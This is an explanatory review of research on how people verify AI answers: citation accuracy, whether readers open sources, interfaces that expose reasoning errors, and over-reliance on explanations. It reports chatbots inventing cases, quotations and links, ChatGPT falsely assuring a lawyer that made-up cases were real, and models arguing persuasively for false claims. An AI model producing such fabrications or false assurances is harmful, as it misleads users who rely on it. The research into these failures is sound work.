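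Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool that starts from what the policy does. Suppose a musician wants to publish certain songs and lyrics and keep everything else private. The tool computes a pattern that matches exactly the files the policy makes public, and a language model shortens it. A program then measures how closely the short pattern matches the exact one and discards it if the match falls below a limit the user sets. A short pattern that passes may still be slightly wrong, and even a small error matters if it involves a confidential folder.

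In the hardest part of a user test on reviewing policy changes, participants were right 39 per cent of the time without the tool and 93 per cent with it. A complete beginner would need some help to read a file pattern, but it shows the musician which files strangers can open, and the musician knows which files those should be.

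## Citations and quotations as evidence

A shop can write its refund policy as formal rules, but such rules can't establish when a museum opened or what a minister said. For claims like these, chatbots increasingly search the web before answering and link to pages they found as citations.

A citation can serve as a certificate for a factual claim, because reading a page is much easier than finding it. It is a weaker certificate than the ring of rivals, since a page can be wrong. To rely on a citation, a reader needs five things to be true:

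| What must be true | Can a program check it? | Can a non-expert check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Usually, by opening the link or searching a catalogue | Yes |
| It contains the passage | Yes, if the quotation is exact | Yes, unless the page is behind a paywall |
| The passage supports the claim | A language model can try, but makes mistakes | Often, if the passage is in plain language |
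| The source is reliable | Only roughly, for instance from a list of known sites | Sometimes |
| No important contrary evidence is missing | No, though it can search for some | No, though they can search for some |

Checking whether a source supports a claim can require knowledge of the subject. Anyone can compare a date in an answer with a date on a page, but a patient may not notice that a chatbot has cited a trial of a different dose, or used a trial that measured relapses to support a claim about deaths.

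### The lawyers who asked ChatGPT

In 2023 a court sanctioned New York lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that one of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. When the lawyer asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT answered that they were real too.

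These replies were not evidence that the cases existed, because ChatGPT had produced them in the same way as the cases. Sarkar explains that when someone asks a language model to account for an earlier answer, the model runs again and predicts another plausible piece of text. It has no record of where the first answer came from, and it can invent a convincing assurance that a court case exists as easily as it can invent the case.

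Searching for the cases in either database ChatGPT had named would have shown whether the cases existed, and it takes no legal training. A chatbot with web access might now actually search for the case, but the user should still open the court record outside the chat.

Invented sources have become fairly rare in assistants that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 1 to 2 per cent of cited links were invented. But a dead link may have pointed to a real source, since websites move and delete pages. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK complained that when assistants invent links to its site, readers may think it has quietly removed a story.

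### A real source and a wrong sentence

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade chatbots' answers about the news. One example concerns Peter Sullivan, a British man who had spent more than 38 years in prison when a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration", and cited a BBC article.

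The BBC article exists and discusses the new investigation, but according to the article, that investigation began "as the appeal was underway". If ChatGPT had printed those words beside its sentence, a program would have found them in the article and passed the quotation as accurate, even though the sentence was wrong. The sentence implies that the police waited for the court to clear Sullivan before looking for the real killer, which the BBC journalist who graded the answer called materially unfair to the police.

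A non-expert could catch this mistake, because catching it only requires noticing the order of two events, but they would have to read both texts slowly. The names, the subject and most of the facts match, so a quick look at the article would probably reassure them.

Other mismatches are harder to spot without some background. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", citing a White House page. According to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries not doing enough about fentanyl trafficking. Someone who skimmed the page for the words "tariffs" and "fentanyl" would have found both and could have missed the error.

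### How often citations support the claims

Amani and colleagues studied chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran controlled tests. They used language models to split the answers into single claims and compare each with the pages the assistant had found. Only 30 to 46 per cent of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Some of the rest were supported by another citation in the same answer, or by a page the assistant had retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in anything it had retrieved. The models' judgements of support matched human ones 93 per cent of the time.

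A reader who follows the nearest link will therefore often fail to find the claim there, even when another page supports it. Failing to find support anywhere is a warning sign, but not proof of an error. In ChatGPT's answers, claims without support averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation.

Long research reports have a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent of the citations were on the right topic, but the cited page supported the claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A reader who checks only that a link works and the page is on topic therefore has little evidence that the page supports the claim.

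Onweller and colleagues found that AI models' citations got worse when the models searched more. When they raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources may therefore be a reason to check more carefully.

These figures may be too harsh, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model hadn't meant it to support. A language model did the grading, and Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand but give no error rate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much better results from another benchmark, with citation accuracy of 78 per cent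 for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025), however, found only 40 to 68 per cent for three AI search engines. These methods differ too much for any single percentage to describe how reliable citations are in general.

The startup Oumi examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports the results for 1,609 short factual questions. About 91 per cent of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39 per cent did so and cited passages that supported every claim. Of the individual claims, 67 per cent had support. Oumi judged the support with its own model, and it sells tools for building such models. A manual check found few mistakes in the model's judgements, but it covered only 25 correct overviews.

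Oumi did the work for the New York Times, whose article the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Google objected that the test questions contained errors and were unlike real searches. Errors in the answer key would affect the 91 per cent more than the support figures, which don't depend on the key. The article reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 to 56 per cent when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb's figures show that these are shares of all 158 questions in that comparison. Among the correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42 to 60 per cent.

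One AI-generated overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would have had good reason to doubt the answer, but would have had to look elsewhere for the right one.

The EBU's journalists graded 2,709 answers about the news that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 14 languages. They found significant sourcing problems, including missing sources, in 31 per cent of the answers. The share was 72 per cent for Gemini and 15 to 24 per cent for the others. The journalists work for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants use, so they had a stake in the result, but they also knew that reporting well. The answers date from May and June 2025,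 and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months.

The medical evidence is weaker. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, note that earlier models often invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. In an older study, *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, researchers checked 30 references that ChatGPT gave about prostate cancer and could not find two of them, even after extensive Google and library searches. On four questions, one or two citations did not directly support the text. Thirty references are too few to estimate a rate for medicine. Amani and colleagues add that questions about health trigger web searches less often than questions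 about travel, so patients may often get an answer with no source to open.

### Do readers open the sources?

People rarely click the sources cited in AI-generated search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. The study counted only the first three sources, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking.

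People rarely open sources, even when judging accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants but did not mention the references to them. The students used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22 per cent and clicking about 12 per cent. Their satisfaction with most of the assistants was above 4 out of 5.

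In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some participants got answers without citations, and others got answers with one or five. In some cases, the researchers had replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, and did so for 9.8 per cent of the answers with citations.

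Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust further. The advantage disappeared when participants had looked at the random links. They rated those answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. Even a glance at the address may therefore protect people a little, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

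Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links raised trust by as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. In *Search Arena* (2025), users cast about 12,000 votes between pairs of AI answers, and the number of citations influenced their preferences even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Training a model on such votes could reward it for adding citations that don't support its claims.

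Interface design can make people look at sources more. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people used a chatbot while writing an essay. On average, they pointed at sources 33 times when these were shown in a sidebar and 26 times when they were in a footer, both significantly more than when people had to hover over the text or expand a section to see them. But people can point at a source without checking that it supports the sentence that cites it.

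### Quotations, passage links and data cells

Few people will read a whole page to check one sentence, so some tools show only the relevant passage. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. Readers can compare each claim with the short quotation beside it, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

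Ordinary assistants often lack this safeguard. In the EBU study, 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and altered a third, changing a trade union leader's statement that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". A simple text comparison with the original articles, rather than with copies supplied by the chatbot, would have caught all three.

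Checking that a quotation's words appear in the source doesn't show who said them. ChatGPT attributed a remark about Ukraine's minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly attributed the remark to the minister Yulia Svyrydenko. An exact quotation can also leave out an important qualification in the next sentence.

A link to the cited passage takes readers to the right place and lets them read the surrounding text. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers that records which characters of a source document each citation refers to. Without such a link, finding the passage can take more work than one might expect. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advises its human checkers to search a source for paraphrases, because the AI writer may have reworded the passage and an exact search would then find nothing.

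A cited passage may not support the claim. In Oumi's test, every citation led to a specific passage, but the passages did not support a third of the claims. Readers may also not notice what kind of source they are reading. Gemini used a Radio France comedy segment as a factual source when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

A tool can link each number in an explanation to the table cell it came from. Suppose a chatbot writes that unemployment in a town rose by 25 per cent, and links to one cell containing 4 per cent and another containing 5. A program can confirm both values and repeat the division, but a reader could still miss that the rate rose by only one percentage point. The cells might also come from a column that covers only men, or from an unreliable survey. Showing the row and column headings next to each cell would let a non-expert notice the wrong column, but not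 the unreliable survey.

When a figure comes from a longer calculation, the reader also needs to know what the formula does. Sarkar mentions tools in which a separate, rule-based program describes the result in words, much as Amazon's templates do for policy rules.

A second language model can also check whether each passage supports its claim, as in the studies above, and flag the claims that aren't supported. If its verdicts match human ones 93 per cent of the time, as in the study by Amani and colleagues, it will differ from a person on one or two claims in an answer with twenty. Readers could use the flags to decide which links to open first.

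### Unreliable sources and missing evidence

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. The post ranked Germain first among technology journalists. A day later, according to the New York Times article, Google listed Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory in South Dakota. The source existed, contained the passage and supported the claim, so no tool that checks quotations or passage links would have flagged the answer.

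A careful reader might notice that the only evidence for Germain's victory was Germain's own website. Other unreliable sources are harder for an outsider to recognize. The Czech broadcaster ČRo found that ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation. Someone who doesn't follow the Czech media would probably take it for an ordinary news site.

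Checking for contrary evidence is even harder, because the reader has to think about pages that the chatbot didn't show. When a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Luckily for him, a newspaper headline about the death appeared just below.

Readers usually see only a small selection of the pages an AI assistant retrieves. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT retrieved about 43 pages per question when it searched and cited about 13 per cent of them. Grok cited less than 2 per cent. The assistants' search engines also favour different websites. Reddit and YouTube were among the main sources for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's results. *DeepTRACE* reports that between 55 and 95 per cent of AI research tools' answers were one-sided, depending on the tool.

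Citations can't show that a chatbot's answer leaves out nothing important, which is the same difficulty as certifying a "no" in the three-team problem. A reader can search for the opposite claim and may find a good source that supports it. If the search finds nothing, contrary evidence may still be on a page that the search engine didn't return.

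## Laying out reasoning so that readers can find errors

Readers have to leave the chat to check a citation, but when a chatbot solves a problem or argues for a conclusion, its answer may already contain everything they need to check it. They still have to find any step that doesn't follow. A drawing that proves a claim can spare them this work, but they have to follow most arguments step by step. Several research groups have tested whether people find more errors when an interface displays the steps differently.

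### What a reader has to keep track of

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use this school problem as an example. A bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches. What is its area in square feet? Here is a wrong solution:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
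3. 60 inches is 5 feet.
4. 120 inches is 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The mistake is in step 4, because 120 inches is 10 feet. Step 5 multiplies correctly but starts from the wrong number, so a reader who checks only that last step will miss the error. The error is easy to trace in a five-line solution, but in a long one readers have to remember what each number stands for, which earlier steps a line relies on, and which lines they have already checked.

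An interface can do some of this work. Showing one step at a time helps readers keep their place. Giving the length the same colour wherever it appears lets them find where a number came from without rereading. A dependency graph shows each step as a box, with arrows from the steps it uses. Here, arrows would run from "5 feet" and "12 feet" to "60 square feet", so readers could see that a mistake in step 4 affects step 5 but not step 3. They would still need to know how many inches are in a foot to check the conversion.

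Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, sets out what the arrows should mean for a mathematics paper. An arrow means that the paper's argument uses one statement to justify another, not that every proof must do so. The record must also distinguish premises that a step needs together from alternative proofs that would each be enough. Park measures a result's depth by the longest chain of arrows leading to it, and its bulk by the number of arrows that lead to it directly or indirectly. The bathroom's area has a depth of three (from tiles to inches to feet to area) and a bulk of eight, counting from the three numbers in the question.

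Park suggests that such graphs could direct reviewers to steps with missing premises, but has not tested this. A graph contains only the premises that a person or a language model has recorded, so it does not show when a step needs another premise that nobody noticed.

Reasoning models write out long working before they reply, and their answers are much harder to follow than the bathroom problem. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in one such text. Four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to their premises, and others complained about its length.

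### Finding errors in school arithmetic

Zhou and colleagues tested 125 students at two US universities on problems like the one about the bathroom. Each student saw solutions in one of four formats:

- Plain text, with all the steps on the page.
- Interactive text (iCoT), which shows one highlighted step at a time.
- An interactive program (iPoT), which writes the steps as lines of simple code and tracks the value of each quantity.
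- An interactive graph (iGraph), which shows the quantities as boxes joined by arrows.

The interactive formats also showed the problem and a short summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour. The wrong solutions came from a collection with nine types of inserted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit, and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they called wrong.

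| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group averaged. The figures for locating the faulty step are more informative, because a student who guessed a step at random would be right only about once in four to seven tries. All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on this measure. The graph scored highest, but its lead over the other two interactive formats on verdicts could be due to chance.

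The experiment hardly measured false alarms. Each student saw only one correct solution, which gives about 30 judgements for each format. A format that made people see errors everywhere would do well in this test but badly with a chatbot that is usually right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and thought adding nine correct solutions would tire the students out.

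The paper also reports the same test statistic (13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, locating errors and time taken. Three different measurements would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The comparisons between plain text and each interactive format have separate statistics, which support the gains in verdicts and locating errors but show no significant difference in time.

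These students also don't represent non-experts, since they knew enough school arithmetic to solve the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues say the results mainly concern people who understand the material. A clearer layout may help such readers notice a slip, but it can't help someone who has never heard of a drug judge whether the dose in step 3 is plausible.

A test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions was less encouraging. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) asked 80 people recruited online to each judge two right and two wrong solutions to similar problems. The AI model Llama 3.3 had made the mistakes itself. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text. The other saw self-contained steps, each with its goal and premises, and could click on a step to highlight the other steps it relied on.

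People rated the self-contained steps easier to use and more useful than ordinary text, but those given the steps judged only 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those given ordinary text. Calling every solution right would have scored 50 per cent. Of the 37 people given self-contained steps, 13 recognized at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 given ordinary text. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that the self-contained steps helped.

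Length may be part of the reason. Solutions in the new format were about three times as long because each step had to repeat information that ordinary text leaves implicit. This repetition reduced what readers had to remember but gave them more to read. Zhou and colleagues avoided this trade-off by keeping the steps the same and changing how the screen displayed them.

### When a graph suits the problem

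*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text and graphs more directly. Its 204 participants read explanations with the same statements either as text with headings and bullet points or as a graph. The graph shortened each statement to a few words, showed the full sentence when people pointed at it, and used different lines for support and objections.

Some participants solved verbal puzzles, such as using a list of somebody's movements that day to work out when they could have gone to the park. Others solved visual puzzles, which involved finding the shape that completes a pattern. Both groups answered each question themselves, read the AI system's explanation and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 explanations argued for a wrong answer.

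On hard verbal puzzles, the graph made people follow wrong explanations 20 percentage points less often, and reject a wrong explanation and choose the right answer 18 points more often. It made no clear difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles it did harm, as people rejected correct explanations 19 points more often and corrected wrong ones 23 points less often.

Wang and colleagues think the graph suits verbal puzzles because each box contains a statement and each arrow an inference, so readers can check them one by one. For a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, which readers have to compare with a picture elsewhere on the screen. Many participants asked for marks on the picture itself.

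Even for verbal puzzles, some of the gain may come from general suspicion rather than better checking. If the graph only helped people tell right from wrong, they should have made clearly better decisions overall, but on hard verbal puzzles the share of explanations they rightly accepted or rejected rose by only about 6 points, which could be chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the graph was more likely to reduce trust in right explanations as well as wrong ones. One participant reported no longer trusting the AI system after finding a mistake. Such suspicion is useful when a third of the explanations are wrong but less so when nearly all are right.

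For both kinds of puzzle, participants preferred the format that helped them less. They found text more satisfying for verbal puzzles and the graph more satisfying for visual ones. On visual puzzles, they also spent less time on each question with the graph (28 seconds, compared with 37 for text). A company that chose a layout by asking its users could easily pick the wrong one. For the same reason, the good ratings that Schröppel's participants gave the self-contained steps are weak evidence that the steps helped them.

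### Highlighted facts and wrong answers

Highlighting is a smaller change. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces highlighted chain of thought, in which a model first repeats the question and marks the facts it selects as important. It then writes its solution and marks the phrases that use those facts. The interface gives each fact and its matching phrases the same colour, so a reader can see where a number came from.

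Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. The answers concerned arithmetic and short reading passages, and came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
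| Right answers judged right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students decided faster and were more willing to believe an answer, whether or not it was right. They accepted about 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without highlights.

The researchers counted running out of time as a verdict of "wrong". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would have raised their score on wrong answers, lowered it on right ones, and made the highlights look more persuasive than they were. The scores also varied a lot between students.

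Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's accuracy in practice, because AI models are right most of the time. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If 90 of 100 answers are right, readers with highlights would judge about 82 of the 100 correctly, and readers without them about 78. But readers with highlights would accept four or five of the ten wrong answers, compared with about three for readers without them. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 90 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch mistakes.

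The answers that fooled people suggest why this happens. One passage described an American football match in which a kicker scored two field goals in the fourth quarter and then a third to end the game. The model answered "two" and did not highlight the third kick. The highlights showed readers that both kicks it had counted were in the passage and gave them no reason to look for another. In another answer, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show that 241 comes from the question, but not that the model multiplied it correctly. A link to a real web page can reassure readers in the same way, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

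Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colour coding from this work, and their students found more errors with it. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Zhou and colleagues combined the colours with other changes, set no time limit and showed students almost nothing but wrong solutions. A proper replication would change only the colours and include a realistic share of wrong answers.

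### When the display contains a verdict

The displays described so far don't mark any step as wrong, so when people find more errors with the graphs of Zhou and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, they are either checking better or becoming more suspicious. Other displays also mark suspected errors, so people can do better just by believing the marks.

Ender, a tool for school geometry, does both (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, *ENDER*, 2026). It displays a proof beside its diagram, and as a student moves through the steps, the diagram shows what the proof has established so far. Ender colours the new claim blue and its premises black, and draws arrows to the claim from the earlier steps it depends on.

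Ender uses red to mark what a proof is missing. One example proof uses the side-angle-side rule, which says that two triangles have the same size and shape if two pairs of sides are equal and so are the angles between them. The proof has established two pairs of equal sides, but the equal angles are not the ones between those sides. Ender colours the angles between the sides red and puts a red question mark where the missing premise should be.

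Harriman and colleagues tested 12 school students aged 14 to 17, six with Ender and six with an ordinary display. Both groups had averaged 81 per cent on an earlier test of basic geometry. Each student then examined eight proofs, five of them wrong. Students with Ender answered 80.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the others 58.2 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, but Harriman and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from 12 students.

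People had written a detailed specification for each proof, including the colour of every mark, so Ender did not detect the wrong steps itself. Students who saw red were partly reading the verdict of someone who had already checked the proof. The gains were largest where that verdict was most useful. Students with Ender did about 36 percentage points better at saying whether a proof contained a mistake and at naming the first wrong step, and 30 points better at correcting it. They did not do significantly better on questions such as whether a rule would still apply at a different point in the proof.

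Keeping track of the proof probably helped too. Students with the ordinary display made 42 errors in remembering what a proof had established, compared with 13 for students with Ender. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of the red marks, because every student with Ender had both.

A pilot suggests that the black and blue marks might do harm on their own. Harriman and colleagues had considered giving the comparison group a diagram with all the proof's claims already marked, but in the pilot such a diagram led students to assume that every statement was valid. They therefore marked only the given facts for that group. Even an accurate diagram of a proof's claims can make them look established, much as highlights made wrong answers more convincing.

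ReasonDiag, a tool that Chen and colleagues built for long AI-written reasoning, uses software to look for errors. A language model splits the reasoning into steps and lists the premises of each. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and a solver tests whether a step follows from its premises. The tool then shows the steps as a graph, marks suspected errors and shows which later steps depend on them. In interviews, 16 users said it helped them understand reasoning and find mistakes, but they had both the graph and the error marks, so the interviews don't show what the graph contributed.

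Some of ReasonDiag's marks will be false alarms, because it also flags claims for which it finds conflicting sources or none. Users can open the evidence behind a mark and decide for themselves, which makes a mark much more useful than a bare verdict. In the bathroom problem, a red mark on step 4 with the note "12 feet is 144 inches" would be a certificate that the step is wrong, and a reader could confirm it with one multiplication.

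Steps without a mark have no such certificate, so a reader who assumes they are correct is trusting the checker to have found every error. The experiment did not deliberately leave out any red marks, so nobody knows how Ender's students would have done if one had been missing. They might have used the arrows to find the error, or taken the absence of red to mean that the proof was sound.

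## Why wrong but plausible explanations convince people

People over-rely on a checker when they accept a faulty step because the checker didn't mark it in red. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, is the most common mistake in experiments where people make decisions with AI help. In most experiments, explanations made no difference or made people more trusting, although researchers had expected them to reduce over-reliance by helping people spot bad reasoning and reject the answer.

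### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They judge success by whether the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. Without more information, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws a path, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate, like a valid split in the three-team problem, and it has the same limitation. If the path crosses a wall, it doesn't support the claim, but there may still be another way through.

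Answers that people can check make even an inaccurate AI system useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and gets 80 per cent right. An AI system gets only 10 per cent right, but supplies evidence that settles whether each answer is correct. The person accepts the system's right answers and sorts the remaining 90 per cent alone, which brings the share sorted correctly to 82 per cent.

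Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people check the AI's answer. They usually show which features of a case influenced the system most. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer is wowed by the special effects. Those words may really have produced the answer, but a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source.

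Fok and Weld list 29 tests from published studies. In 24 of them, by their judgement, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, the person and the system together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they did beat it, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In all five tests where the explanation did allow verification, the pair did better than either alone. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence that verification matters than a successful prediction would be.

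Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one has the shortest route. Fok and Weld predict that drawing a path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to all three will. Drawing all three would certainly save work. But a viewer comparing them still can't tell whether the system has missed a shorter route to one of the exits, so any improvement would depend partly on trust.

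### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people recruited online. The paper treats checking as a choice: people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer, and go along with the AI system when checking doesn't seem worth it.

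Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI system was a simulation whose mistakes the researchers controlled. It named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. When it drew a path to a wrong exit, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then continued without it.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
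|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn path | 340 | The path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| A drawn path or written directions | 340 | Over-reliance was lower with the drawn path |
| How obvious the display made a wrong path | 286 | The more obvious the mistake, the less over-reliance |
| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus |
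| The pay people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for harder mazes and for drawn paths |

(Some people's results count in more than one of the first three studies.)

People can find the exit of a 10-by-10 maze almost as easily as they can check a suggested path, so the path saves them little effort. Finding the exit of a 50-by-50 maze is slow, but tracing a suggested path is still fairly quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to help in 25-by-25 mazes as well, but found no clear effect.

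The written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", contain the same information as the drawn path, but readers have to match every word to a square. People who got these directions over-relied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. A chatbot's explanation can therefore be complete and still fail to reduce over-reliance because checking it is too tedious.

In the most obvious display, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version, and the blue line showed them where the mistake was, much as Ender's red marks did. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer itself.

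The effect of the bonus supports the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice, but the task was a maze, which anyone can solve with enough effort. Greater effort helps non-experts only if there is something they can check. A patient reading about a drug interaction has much more at stake than 50 cents, and may still be unable to check the explanation.

### Explanations against search results

Most factual claims don't come with steps that a reader can trace. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people check such claims better with an AI explanation or with search results. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so the model's error rate is out of date, but how people responded to its errors is still of interest.

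Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. One true claim, for example, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Of the five groups of participants, one saw only the claims. The others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT had the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

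| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

On average, people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people who read the paragraphs and 59 per cent for people with no help. They also took one minute per claim, while people who read the paragraphs took two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people with no help, and less accurate than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely stopped to question the wrong ones.

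At these rates, readers judge more claims correctly with explanations than with Wikipedia paragraphs if the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Today's models would easily exceed that accuracy on claims like these. A better model's explanations would therefore look even more helpful on average, although readers might accept its remaining mistakes just as often.

Reading the paragraphs as well as the explanation didn't clearly help people catch wrong explanations, although it took them 2.7 minutes per claim. Seeing ChatGPT argue both sides did help, but it made people less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. Many participants chose whichever side seemed stronger, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for either, sometimes by inventing evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated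 that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, and correctly stated that he ranked fifth when arguing against it.

When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it said that a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then listed facts that made it true. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers may have lost one of the few warning signs they could use without knowing the subject.

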